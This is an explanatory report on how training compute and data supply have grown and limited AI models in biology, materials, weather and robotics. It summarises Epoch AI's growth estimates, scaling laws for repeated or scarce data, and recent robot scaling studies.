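Materials models pose the same counting problem as GraphCast. An interatomic potential applies its parameters to every atom in a structure, and often to every pair of neighbouring atoms. Suppose a lab trains one with 50 million parameters for ten passes over 100 million structures of 50 atoms each. If each parameter acts once per atom, the run takes 1.5×10¹⁹ FLOP. If each acts once per neighbouring pair, and an atom has 40 neighbours, the run takes 40 times as much, 6×10²⁰ FLOP, even though the published facts are the same.

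These numbers are invented, but the same difficulty applies to the field's best-known models: Google DeepMind's GNoME, which searches for stable crystals, Microsoft's MatterGen, which proposes new ones, and Meta's UMA, an interatomic potential. Adding them to the table requires either a layer-by-layer count of operations or the number and type of chips and the training time, because parameter counts and dataset sizes are not enough. A materials training run that used as much compute as Evo 2's would need about 2,500 H100s for a month at 35% utilisation.

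### How fast biology models have grown

Epoch AI first measured the growth in training compute for biological sequence models in early 2024, using a dataset of nearly a hundred models. After excluding each year's smallest models, it found that training compute had grown 8.7- to 10.4-fold a year over the previous six years, compared with roughly fivefold a year for frontier models. If that trend had continued, biological models would soon have caught up with frontier models in training compute.

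Epoch AI's expanded dataset changed the conclusion. Announcing it in 2025, Villalobos and Atanasov described rapid growth from 2017 to 2021 and a relative slowdown afterwards. The trend study quantified this pattern. By then the dataset held 361 models, and Epoch had compute estimates for 163 of them: 66 language models and 97 specialised ones. To track only the leading models, Epoch kept those that ranked among the four largest of their kind at release, which left 18 language models and 17 specialised ones.

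Epoch then fitted a straight trend line, as it did for robot models, and a line with one bend, testing every month as the bend point. The bent line fitted better for both groups. Compute has grown by a factor of 3.7 a year for protein language models since their bend in May 2021, and by a factor of 2.2 a year for specialised models since theirs in May 2022.

With so few models, the results depend on where the cut-off lies:

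| Models kept | Protein language models: bend | Growth a year since | Specialised models: bend | Growth a year since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest at release | May 2021 | 4.0 times (2.0 to 7.5) | December 2020 | 2.3 times (1.3 to 4.4) |
| Four largest | May 2021 | 3.7 times (2.0 to 6.0) | May 2022 | 2.2 times (1.1 to 7.4) |
| Ten largest | September 2021 | 2.7 times (0.7 to 8.3) | December 2022 | 4.3 times (0.3 to 22) |

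The brackets show confidence intervals. For language models, the central estimate stays between 2.7 and 4.0 whichever cut-off Epoch uses. For specialised models, it almost doubles when the group expands from the top four models to the top ten, and the interval becomes too wide to be informative, running from a two-thirds fall each year to a 22-fold rise. Epoch prefers the top four because the top ten includes models far from the frontier, while the top one leaves only 11 models in each category.

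The dates are also uncertain. With the top four models, the interval for the bend runs from December 2020 to October 2022 for language models and from January 2020 to November 2022 for specialised models.

The bend is less certain than the dates suggest. Epoch chose between the straight and the bent line with the Bayesian information criterion, which weighs closeness of fit against the number of parameters. The bent line scored better by 2.1 points for language models, a thin margin, and by 6.7 points for specialised models. When Epoch redrew its sample 1,000 times, the 90% interval for each comparison included results that favoured the straight line by up to about 4 points. A slowdown fits the data better, but a single steady trend could have produced similar data.

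Missing models are less of a worry. Epoch's data leaves out many biology models, especially those from before 2020, but a training run well above the trend line would probably have attracted attention.

Epoch AI's later survey covers 1,196 biology-related models released since September 2024. Epoch used AI to read and classify most of them and reviewed 72 by hand. It has compute estimates for only a small subset, because the field's architectures vary too much for a single method of counting FLOP. The estimates range from 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 15 minutes on one A100, to 10²⁴. Epoch estimates that the largest biology-specific runs use two orders of magnitude less compute than frontier training, in line with the ratio for Evo 2. It also judges that data limits biology models more than compute does.

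The survey also found that 253 of the models, about one in five, are adaptations of an existing model. The most common starting point is ESM-2, a family of protein language models from Meta, with 58 models derived from it. Adapting it takes little compute even when the original training is included, because those runs were small. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) calculates the training compute of the 150-million-parameter version in two ways. Counting operations over 500,000 training steps of about 2 million tokens gives 9×10²⁰ FLOP, and scaling from a similar model with a published total gives 1.0×10²¹. A model adapted from this version therefore builds on less than a thousandth of the compute used to train ESM3.

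### Which gaps are widening

At Epoch's central estimates, both biology gaps are growing. Frontier compute rises fivefold a year, while compute for protein language models rises 3.7-fold, so that gap widens by a factor of 1.35 each year and doubles in a little over two years. For specialised models, whose compute rises 2.2-fold a year, the gap doubles in about ten months. But the intervals for the two biology growth rates extend to 6.0 and 7.4, both above five, so the trend study alone doesn't rule out that biology compute was growing as fast as frontier compute.

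The ratios in the table jump from 36 for ESM3 to 220 for Evo 2, partly because Grok 4 was unusually large and came out five months after Evo 2. Comparing each model with Epoch's trend line for frontier models at its release date removes that effect. On that basis, frontier models used about 13 times as much compute as xTrimoPGLM, 34 times as much as ESM3, 47 times as much as Evo 2 and 230 times as much as EDEN-28B.

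The gap has therefore widened at every step, most of all at the last. If the largest biology runs had grown 3.7-fold a year from ESM3 onwards, the largest would have used 8×10²⁴ FLOP by January 2026. EDEN-28B used a quarter of that, slightly less than Evo 2 used eleven months earlier. EDEN-28B is only one model, though, and Basecamp Research trained it on all the data the company had at the time, so the model's size may reflect that dataset more than the state of the field.

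The gap is probably also widening for structure predictors, but the evidence is one loose comparison with AlphaFold and the 2.2-fold growth rate, which has a very wide interval.

Epoch's biology datasets do not cover weather or materials models, so these growth rates do not apply to them. For weather, GraphCast gives a fairly solid starting point in 2022. If weather emulators had stayed at GraphCast's level, the ratio of Grok 4's training compute to theirs would be about 67,000. It would be under 2,000 if someone has trained the largest AERIS model for ten passes over its data. For materials, even the starting point is uncertain.

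Unpublished models could more easily alter the compute estimates for biology than those for frontier language models. Universities produce most of the models in Epoch AI's survey, and Epoch has little insight into what biotech and pharmaceutical companies train in-house. A company running 1,000 H100s for three months at 35% utilisation would use 2.7×10²⁴ FLOP, more than Evo 2's training compute. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate used for Grok 4, that would cost about $4 million.

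## How the supply of data limits useful compute

Evo 2's training run cost about $4 million, and many companies could afford a larger one, so the price of compute cannot be the only reason biology and robotics models are small. A limited supply of data may be another. Under the scaling law L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, enlarging the network (N) without adding data (D) moves the loss toward E + B/D^b, and extra compute eventually barely lowers it.

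### How much compute a dataset can absorb

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade parameters against tokens, because training compute is 6ND. If the exponents a and b are equal, which is roughly true for text, the loss is lowest when the size penalty equals the data penalty, so the best number of tokens per parameter is (B/A)^(1/a) at every budget. The usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that this requires B to be about 2.85 times A when the exponent is about 0.35. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) found almost exactly that ratio when they fitted runs on web text, with A = 521, B = 1,488 and an exponent of 0.353, which gives 19.6 tokens per parameter.

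At 20 tokens per parameter, N is D/20, so:

C = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 D²

DeepMind used 5.9×10²³ FLOP to train Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens. At the same ratio of tokens to parameters, a run the size of Grok 4's, 5×10²⁶ FLOP, would need about 41 trillion tokens and 2 trillion parameters. Compute rises with the square of the data when this ratio is fixed, so a hundred times the compute needs only ten times the data. The 5,000-fold gap in compute between Grok 4 and the robot training of GR00T-N1.5 corresponds to about 70 times the data.

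A developer can use more compute than 0.3 D², but half of the avoidable loss at that point is due to limited data, so a larger network can remove at most the other half unless the developer reuses the data. Many developers deliberately stay well below 0.3 D². *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter because a small model is cheaper to run. Robotics developers have another reason to keep models small, since a robot has to react in time.

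The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is somewhat uncertain even for text. Muennighoff and colleagues point out that Hoffmann and colleagues' published formula, fitted to a different text collection, recommends 40 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget, which implies 60 tokens per parameter and a compute rule of 0.1 D². *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found the published formula inconsistent with Hoffmann and colleagues' other methods. It also cites work in which higher-quality text lowered the best ratio.

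### A worked example for robots

Suppose a company has 500,000 hours of robot recordings, about as many as Generalist used for GEN-1. Its policy takes in five frames a second and turns each frame into 256 tokens.

500,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 5 frames × 256 tokens = 2.3×10¹² tokens

0.3 × (2.3×10¹²)² = 1.6×10²⁴ FLOP

The dataset is large enough to support a training run with slightly more compute than the largest robot model of 2025 used. For a run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP, the company would need about 18 times as many hours of data, or 8.9 million.

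Smaller datasets can absorb far less compute. NVIDIA trained GR00T N1.7 on about 40,000 hours of real and simulated data. With the same encoding, that is 1.8×10¹¹ tokens, which can absorb 10²² FLOP, but NVIDIA appears to have used ten times as much compute. DROID's 350 hours would absorb 8×10¹⁷ FLOP, or about 40 minutes on one H100.

These figures suggest that NVIDIA has already used more compute than is efficient for its data, but they depend heavily on how the video is encoded. Video frames are highly redundant, since in a fifth of a second a gripper moves a few centimetres and the rest of the kitchen stays still. If only one token in ten carried new information, the efficient amount of compute for the 500,000 hours would be a hundredth as large, or 1.6×10²² FLOP.

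The number of tokens is also partly the developer's choice. *Mind to Hand* (2025) describes Lumo-1, a policy that the robotics company Astribot trained on about 407 billion tokens of robot and image-text data. Astribot accepted images of 3,136 to 230,400 pixels and let the number of tokens vary with resolution. If tokens rise in proportion to pixels, the token count for the same hours of recording can vary 73-fold, and 0.3 D² can vary 5,400-fold.

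The number of tokens in a movement also depends on how it is encoded. A common encoding uses one token for every number in a movement command. With six numbers each for two arms and a torso, 40 time steps take 720 tokens. Astribot's encoding keeps only the main waypoints and needs at most 30 tokens for the same movement. Astribot also studied how its model scales with compute, and that study is more relevant to robots than a ratio measured on text.

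The factor of 18 is more reliable than the total of 1.6×10²⁴ FLOP. The frame rate and the tokens per frame cancel out if the company encodes new hours in the same way as old ones, and the ratio of 20 cancels out if the ratio stays constant, whatever its value. But the new hours must also be as varied as the old ones, so another eight million hours of folding the same shirts would not count.

For protein structures, the rule errs in the other direction and underestimates how much compute is useful. Laboratories have solved a few hundred thousand structures by experiment. At 300 amino acids per structure and one token per amino acid, 250,000 structures give 75 million tokens. Under the rule, that is enough data for only 1.7×10¹⁵ FLOP of training, which an H100 performs in about five seconds. AlphaFold made good use of roughly 1.5×10²² FLOP, nine million times as much.

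A protein's structure contains far more information than its amino acid sequence, because it specifies the position of every atom. AlphaFold also works on pairs of amino acids. Counting every pair as a token raises the total to 1.5×10²⁰ FLOP, which is still a hundredth of the compute actually used. The remainder presumably comes from repeated passes over the data and from a network that applies its parameters many times to each pair. A dataset with few tokens can therefore support a great deal of useful training.

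### Training on the same data again

A developer without new data can train on the same data again. Each full pass through the data is called an epoch. To measure how much repeated data helps, Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 language models with up to 9 billion parameters, some of them for hundreds of epochs.

They assumed that a model learns a fixed share of what is left in the data on each pass, so that every repeat is worth a little less than the one before. If each repeat kept 75% of the previous one's value, five passes would be worth 1 + 0.75 + 0.56 + 0.42 + 0.32 = 3.05 passes over fresh data. No number of passes could be worth more than 4. For real use they replaced the sum with a smooth approximation:

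D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D′ is the amount of fresh data that would have had the same effect. The constant R* sets how quickly repeats lose value. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted R* = 15.4, so each repeat is worth about 6% less than the one before.

| Passes over the data | Worth this many passes over fresh data |
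|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| No limit | 16.4 |

The first few repeats of a dataset are almost as useful as new data. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained four times on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion. With only 100 million tokens, the loss was lowest when the network and the number of passes were both 20 to 60 times larger than single-pass training would call for. This used about 7,000 times the compute and cut the loss by more than half.

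In the robot example, the formula predicts that repeating the existing data would achieve more than four-fifths of the reduction in avoidable loss that 41 trillion fresh tokens would bring, without any new recordings. The formula treats surplus parameters in the same way as repeated tokens, with a decay constant of 5.3. With 5×10²⁶ FLOP and 2.3 trillion distinct tokens, the best choice is then about 27 passes over the data with a network of 1.3 trillion parameters. This lowers the avoidable loss from 0.129 to 0.061, compared with 0.047 for the fresh tokens.

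The formula overestimates the value of heavy repetition because it allows repeats to become worthless but never harmful. In practice, a network trained too many times on the same examples starts to memorise them and gets worse on new ones, which is called overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this happen and removed the affected runs before fitting the formula. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also found that the loss rose after too many repeats, both when training a model from scratch and when adapting an existing one.

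Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, include the harm from repeating data in their scaling law. They trained hundreds of models of up to a billion parameters for up to 16 epochs. The simplest version of their law treats repeated tokens as new and adds a penalty of P × R × N/U, where R is the number of repeats, N/U is the size of the network relative to the data, and P is a constant they fitted as 0.023. For the robot example, with 27 passes and 1.3 trillion parameters, the penalty is 0.35, about five times the improvement that Muennighoff and colleagues' formula predicts, so the run would make the model worse.

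Both results are extrapolations, because the network in the example is more than a thousand times larger than any Lovelace and colleagues used for their fit, and all the constants come from text data. Lovelace and colleagues' law fits both groups' repeated-data runs better, so it is safer to use where the two disagree. The two results differ little up to about four passes over the data.

The two laws also lead to opposite recommendations for how to use extra compute. Muennighoff and colleagues recommend a smaller network and more passes over the data. Lovelace and colleagues traced this recommendation to the constants in the underlying scaling law, which came from other researchers' runs. When they refitted the law to Muennighoff and colleagues' own data, the recommendation reversed. They then trained models to test both recommendations. With 500 million distinct tokens and 2×10¹⁹ FLOP, a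 2.2-billion-parameter network trained for three passes beat a 950-million-parameter one trained for seven. Larger networks are harder to use on robots, which need networks that run fast.

Developers can also supplement scarce data with related data. Muennighoff and colleagues replaced up to half of their English text with computer code and saw no decline in performance on language tasks, so adding code effectively doubled the data. NVIDIA tried a similar approach by including video of human hands in GR00T N1.7's training data.

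### Getting more from a fixed dataset

Overfitting depends partly on how developers train a network. Weight decay, a standard setting, pulls every parameter slightly towards zero during training, making it harder for the network to memorise its data. Lovelace and colleagues found that using ten times the usual weight decay cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%. In the robot example, this would reduce the penalty from 0.35 to 0.11, which is still larger than the predicted improvement.

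In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model can get from a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute. They trained mostly on 200 million tokens. With ordinary settings, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one. With about 30 times the usual weight decay, the loss kept falling as the model grew, even at 140 times the size given by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

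Training several models separately and averaging their predictions, known as ensembling, helped more than enlarging a single model. Kim and colleagues' best ensemble, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, matched what the ordinary recipe would have achieved with 3.75 times the data. By extrapolating to infinitely many infinitely large models, they estimated a limit of 5.17 times. Each of the five models probably went through the data 16 times, which makes about 10²⁰ FLOP in all, or 10,000 times the compute used to train one model on 200 million tokens at 20 tokens per parameter. Compute can therefore replace some data, but it takes a lot of compute to do so. This method would not be enough for a robotics company that needs 18 times its present hours of data.

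An ensemble is slow to run, but a single smaller model can be trained to keep most of its benefit. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained a single model on that text and the original data. The single model was an eighth of the ensemble's size and kept 83% of the benefit.

Their largest claimed saving in data, 17.5-fold, comes from the case most like robotics, in which a developer adapts a pretrained model to a new domain. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model further on 4 billion tokens of mathematics. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, against 39.2% for a model trained in the standard way on 73 billion tokens. But part of the gain came from updating the model on smaller batches of text, not from extra compute. That change alone raised the score with 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, and they did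 not apply it to the 73-billion-token model.

Synthetic data can add to these gains. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that training on rephrased versions of the original documents improved even the estimated limit for very large ensembles, but training on text that a model generated without a source document did not.

Another approach changes the training task. An ordinary language model predicts the next token from the ones before it. A diffusion language model fills in tokens hidden at random, so it has different tokens to predict on each pass over the same text. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 models of each kind on 25 to 100 million distinct tokens. They fitted an R* of about 500 for diffusion models and 31 for ordinary ones. For diffusion models, repeated data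 stayed almost as good as fresh data for up to 100 epochs. On 100 million tokens, the best diffusion model reached a loss of 3.55 after 500 epochs, while the best ordinary model reached 3.71 after 50.

Diffusion models learn slowly at first, so they overtake ordinary ones only with a lot of compute. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that the compute needed to overtake them grows as the number of distinct tokens to the power 2.17. Extending their formula to the 2.3 trillion tokens of the robot example gives about 10²⁹ FLOP, far more than any training run has used so far. For DROID, the formula gives about 2×10²² FLOP, which is feasible.

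That extrapolation may be too pessimistic. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter diffusion model on 10 billion tokens of Python code, repeated about 150 times. It overtook an ordinary model of the same size at around 1.5×10²² FLOP, below the 10²⁴ FLOP that the formula gives. However, they compared models with matched settings, whereas the formula compares the best models of each kind.

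Diffusion may not be necessary for getting more out of limited data. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 0.6 billion parameters on 3 billion tokens for 120 epochs. The diffusion model averaged 48.1% on six language tests, and an ordinary model averaged 46.8%. An ordinary model with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, reached 51.3%. They concluded that most of diffusion's benefit comes from hiding tokens at random. However, Prabhudesai and colleagues had tried hiding tokens and a different form of dropout on ordinary models without success, and Ni and colleagues found that noise helped ordinary models but did not close the gap with diffusion models. In all three studies, standard settings wasted much of a small dataset. Prabhudesai and colleagues expect their findings to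 carry over to robotics, but they tested only text.

### What expensive data does to a compute budget

In robotics and much of science, developers have to pay for data, so the practical question is how to divide a budget between data and compute. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, derived an answer from a new formula:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ

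L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. T is the number of training examples, including repeats, and D is the number of distinct examples. The three terms of h represent a network that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting. With D fixed, the overfitting term eventually outgrows the others as the network grows, so beyond a certain size a larger network does worse even with unlimited compute. In that case, the older limit of E + B/D^b is too low.

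Bryant and Liu tested their formula on five published sets of language model runs and on their own experiments with image recognition, a fluid-flow problem and children's stories. They fitted it and rival formulas to part of each dataset, then used each formula to predict the rest. Their formula had the lowest error in 16 of 18 comparisons. Their own experiments were tiny, using 6×10¹⁸ FLOP in total, but they covered images and fluid flow as well as text.

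Bryant and Liu then kept the total budget constant and raised the price of data. The table gives the price of one token as the number of FLOP that the same money would buy.

| Price of one token | Best network (parameters) | Distinct tokens | Passes | Share of budget spent on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 5.2 billion | 320 billion | 1 | 0% |
| 10¹⁰ FLOP (web text) | 4.4 billion | 120 billion | 2.7 | 12% |
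| 10¹² FLOP (licensed text) | 1.2 billion | 6.3 billion | 80 | 63% |
| 10¹³ FLOP (experts or simulation) | 210 million | 860 million | 1,250 | 86% |

Robot data probably belongs near the bottom. If an hour of recording cost $50 and an H100-hour cost $2, a token in the worked example would cost as much as about 7×10¹² FLOP of compute.

The best amount of training compute falls about sevenfold from the top row to the bottom row, so a robotics company should buy less compute than a language model company with the same budget. But Bryant and Liu chose the overfitting constants for illustration, and 1,250 passes is more than most of the repetition studies tested. A sevenfold reduction is also far too small to explain a gap of several thousand times, so on this calculation most of the gap would have to come from smaller total budgets.

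### Four kinds of data supply

The ways to get more data differ by field, so what would make a larger training run worthwhile differs too. The table compares the training compute each dataset can support at 20 tokens per parameter with the compute developers used. The robot row assumes the encoding from the worked example, and the weather row counts each grid point as a token.

| Dataset | Tokens | Absorbs (FLOP) | Used (FLOP) |
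|---|---|---|---|
| Text, Llama 3.1-405B | 1.6×10¹³ | 7×10²⁵ | 3.8×10²⁵ |
| Robot data, GR00T N1.7 | 1.8×10¹¹ | 1×10²² | about 1×10²³ |
| Solved protein structures, AlphaFold | 7.5×10⁷ | 2×10¹⁵ | about 1.5×10²² |
| Protein sequences, ESM3 | 7.7×10¹¹ | 1.8×10²³ | 1.1×10²⁴ |
| DNA, Evo 2 | 9.3×10¹² | 2.6×10²⁵ | 2.25×10²⁴ |
| Past weather, GraphCast | 6×10¹⁰ | 1×10²¹ | 7.5×10²¹ |

Robot recordings and experimental protein structures both take skilled people's time to produce. Money can buy more of either, though how fast and at what price are separate questions. Because useful compute grows with the square of the amount of data (0.3 D²), ten times as many hours of robot recordings would justify a hundred times the training compute.

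Materials labs can use compute to simulate training data for interatomic potentials, and robotics developers can do the same to some extent. NVIDIA needed about 127 L40 chip-hours to generate each hour of synthetic robot video. At that rate, generating 8.9 million hours would take roughly 2.5×10²⁶ FLOP at 35% utilisation. That is about half as much as the training run that would use them, so a company that could afford the run could also pay to generate the video. Quality is the harder problem, because a policy or potential also learns the simulator's errors, and more simulated data does not remove them.

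Biologists have deposited enormous numbers of DNA and protein sequences in public databases. Evo 2 used less than a tenth of the compute its data would support under the rule for text, which is 20 tokens per parameter, and EDEN-28B used an even smaller fraction. By this measure, genome models have the clearest room for larger training runs on existing data. But a DNA letter carries much less information than a word, and related species share long stretches of their genomes, so Evo 2's 9.3 trillion letters contain far less information than 9.3 trillion tokens of text. ESM3 has already used more compute than the rule gives for its protein data.

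The weather record used to train emulators covers about 40 years and gains one more each year, a 2.5% increase, while frontier training compute grows fivefold annually. Developers can use a finer grid, which multiplies the tokens without adding new weather events, or train on the same decades repeatedly. They can also train on the output of climate simulations, in which case the supply of data depends on compute and on the simulations' accuracy.

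## What larger training runs have achieved in robotics

Formulas fitted to text suggest that most robot datasets are too small to make good use of a frontier-sized training run. Since late 2025, several robotics developers have measured the gains directly by training similar models on more data or with more compute. Adding data kept improving the robots, in one case up to a million hours of data. On a fixed collection of public data, though, extra compute was barely lowering the error by the time training reached about 10²³ FLOP.

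These studies report prediction error and task success. Prediction error is the difference between a model's output and recordings kept out of training, for instance between the movement it proposes and the movement a person made. A computer can measure this over thousands of hours of recordings. Task success is the share of attempts in which a robot finishes the job, and a person has to set up every attempt. With 20 attempts and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is 11 percentage points. A policy with low prediction error can still drop a cup, and the recordings may not show what to do next.

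### Generalist's models

Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes a model that the company trained on 270,000 hours of people handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces. To measure what the data was worth, Generalist pretrained copies of the model on different amounts of it, then trained each copy further on 16 sets of tasks. The error on a task set followed a power law:

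L(D) = (D_c/D)^a

L is the prediction error after the task training, D is the number of recorded movements used in pretraining, and D_c and a are constants fitted for each task set. If a were 0.1, each tenfold increase in data would cut the error by 21%. Some error will always remain, because two people never fold a shirt in exactly the same way. The formula leaves out this irreducible error and implies that enough data would bring the error to zero, so it cannot hold indefinitely.

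Model size also mattered. A model with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early in training, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. Generalist calls this "ossification" and suggests that physical skill requires a minimum network size. A simpler explanation may be that every small network levels off eventually. In the standard scaling law for text, the loss of a network with N parameters can never fall below E + A/N^a, where E, A and a are constants.

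Generalist gives compute only relative to the 7-billion-parameter model, but the speed of its data pipeline allows a rough conversion to FLOP. The pipeline can supply 6.85 years of recordings, or about 60,000 hours, per day of training, so one pass through the whole dataset takes four and a half days. At five frames a second and 256 tokens a frame, the encoding assumed earlier for robot data, one pass with the largest model takes about 5×10²² FLOP, half of what NVIDIA used on robot data for GR00T-N1.5.

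The company also tested the models on real robots, with evaluators who did not know which model they were watching. More pretraining data led to higher success rates when each model had only 5.6 hours of task-specific data. The best results, up to 99%, came from combining the full pretraining dataset with more than 550 hours of task-specific data.

In Generalist's own curves, the error was still falling as the dataset grew, which fits poorly with the company's conclusion that robotics is no longer limited by data. Generalist was also collecting 10,000 more hours of data a week.

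Generalist reports that GEN-1, trained on half a million hours of data, averaged a 99% success rate on three tasks (servicing robot vacuums, folding boxes and packing phones). GEN-0 averaged 64%, and the same model without pretraining averaged 19%, a difference due to pretraining alone. The further gain to 99% can't be attributed to any single change, because Generalist added data and compute, changed the algorithms, and used reinforcement learning to let the model learn from its own attempts. GEN-1 did not reach 99% on some other tasks the company tried.

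Generalist tested GEN-1.5, the next version, on ten short, simple tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. After a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training, the robot succeeded in 59% of attempts. Ten small parameter updates, using five minutes of data per task, raised this to 83%. Earlier in pretraining, the model had needed hundreds of updates to learn a new task.

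Prediction error fell throughout the eight months of pretraining, and Generalist does not yet see a plateau. But Generalist also changed the architecture and the algorithms during that time, so the decline cannot be attributed to compute alone. If the pipeline ran at GEN-0's speed the whole time and the network still had 7 billion parameters, the run used about 3×10²⁴ FLOP. That would be twice the total for the largest robot model of 2025 and about 1/180 of the total for Grok 4.

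### More compute on public data

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), from Meta and its academic partners, provides the most detailed measurements of compute. The team trained models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters, using 2×10¹⁹ to 9.5×10²² FLOP, on a combination of 23 public datasets covering 12 kinds of robot. The datasets hold 15,022 hours of video but only 6,692 hours of robot action, because several cameras often filmed the same movement.

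RoboJEPA is a world model that predicts grids of numbers rather than pictures. A separate, fixed network condenses each camera image into a grid. RoboJEPA takes the current grid and a planned movement and predicts the grid a moment later. To control a robot, the system starts from a photograph of the finished task. It uses the model to simulate many movement sequences, picks the one whose predicted outcome is closest to the photograph, carries out the first movement and plans again. Planning several steps ahead takes several seconds with the largest model.

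Zholus and colleagues measured the error on scenes absent from the training data and fitted what they call a second-order power law:

L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

C is training compute and E is the irreducible error. The exponent changes with compute. In an ordinary power law it is constant, so every tenfold increase in compute removes the same share of the avoidable error (the error above E). For held-out recordings from DROID, the fitted constants are E = 0.218, A = 7.96×10⁻¹⁹, α = 1.91 and γ = 0.02308. Going from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP removes about 46% of the avoidable error, and going from 10²² to 10²³ removes about 67%, so the curve drops quickly to E and then flattens.

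The table compares this law with the ordinary power law fitted to the same runs.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Error, second-order law | Error, ordinary power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 0.288 | 0.286 |
| 10²² | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| 10²³ | 0.223 | 0.219 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.218 | 0.195 |

Up to 10²² FLOP, the two laws give almost identical predictions. For a run a thousand times larger than the largest one, the second-order law predicts a 2% improvement and the ordinary law predicts 11%. To choose between them, Zholus and colleagues fitted both laws to models of up to 2 billion parameters, then used them to predict the error of the two larger models. The second-order law missed by 0.0006 on the DROID data and the ordinary law by 0.0020. A third formula, which fitted nearly as well as the second-order law, gave almost the same floor. The researchers concluded that RoboJEPA is close to saturation with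 its present data and training method, and that further progress will probably need more, and more varied, robot data.

A nearly flat error curve can hide large changes in what a robot can do. Between 10²⁰ and 10²³ FLOP the fitted error falls by less than a quarter, but over roughly the same range the models acquired four different skills in a simulated kitchen:

| Skill | Compute at which it appeared (FLOP) |
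|---|---|
| Moving the gripper to a target | about 10²⁰ |
| Moving while holding an object | about 3×10²⁰ |
| Reaching around an obstacle | about 10²¹, levelling off near 10²² |
| Pushing an object towards a target | about 10²² |

Success on a real robot arm was also still rising. The table shows success rates for the two largest models and for two vision-language-action models from Physical Intelligence.

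| Model | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π0-FAST | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | 5% | 0% | 53% |

Zholus and colleagues warn against treating this comparison as a contest, because Physical Intelligence's models received written instructions instead of a photograph and had extra training on DROID. The 8-billion-parameter model beat the smaller one on all three tasks, but it still failed at nearly three-quarters of its pick-and-place attempts. Its success rate could therefore rise considerably, even if its prediction error can't fall much further.

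Astribot also tested the effect of repeating a fixed dataset. *Mind to Hand* applies Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for repeated text to pick-and-place recordings, keeping the network size constant. The predicted losses closely matched the measured ones, so repeated robot data seems to lose value in much the same way as repeated text. The comparison covers only validation loss, so it does not show how often a robot succeeds after a given number of repeats. Astribot also altered the lighting and viewpoint of its images. A model trained only on the originals did badly on altered images, while one trained on altered copies did better on them and on entirely new scenes.

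### More hours of data

In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) pretrained a policy called LingBot-VLA on 3,000 to 20,000 hours of recordings from nine kinds of two-armed robot and tested it on 25 real-world tasks. Success rose steadily with the hours of data on each of three robot types and showed no sign of levelling off at 20,000 hours.

The success rates were still low. On a full set of 100 tasks, the best version of LingBot-VLA completed 17% of its attempts and π0.5 completed 13%. On a simulated benchmark with different tasks, the same LingBot-VLA scored 87–89%, so high scores in simulation are weak evidence that a policy will do well on unfamiliar real tasks.

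The Chinese company Xiaomi varied both the amount of training data and the size of the model. Its workers recorded more than 100,000 hours of data with hand-held grippers, which capture the movement of a robot-like hand without a robot. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports experiments with pretraining on about 20,000 of those hours, followed by tests on real robots in rooms that were new to them. Without this pretraining, the robots succeeded in 26% of attempts. Using an eighth of the 20,000 hours raised the success rate to 53%, half raised it to 69%, and all of them raised it to 75%.

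With all 20,000 hours of data, models of roughly 2, 5 and 10 billion parameters reached task success rates of 61%, 75% and 79%. Xiaomi considers the amount of data the main bottleneck, because prediction error improved more with data than with model size. The task success rates support this less clearly. Starting from an eighth of the data, each doubling added about 7 points on average, while each doubling of model size added about 9. The last doubling of data added 6 points and the last doubling of model size added 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

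Xiaomi says it used only a fifth of its large private collection of recordings in these experiments because it did not have enough compute. It did train the final model on the full dataset.

Video of people working with their hands is easier to collect than robot recordings because it requires only a head-mounted camera. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained models at NVIDIA on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of this video. Software estimated wrist and finger positions, and the models learned to predict how the hands would move. The error fell by a constant amount for each tenfold increase in hours, and a straight line fitted to this trend explained 99.8% of the variation. Models trained on the smaller datasets overfitted early.

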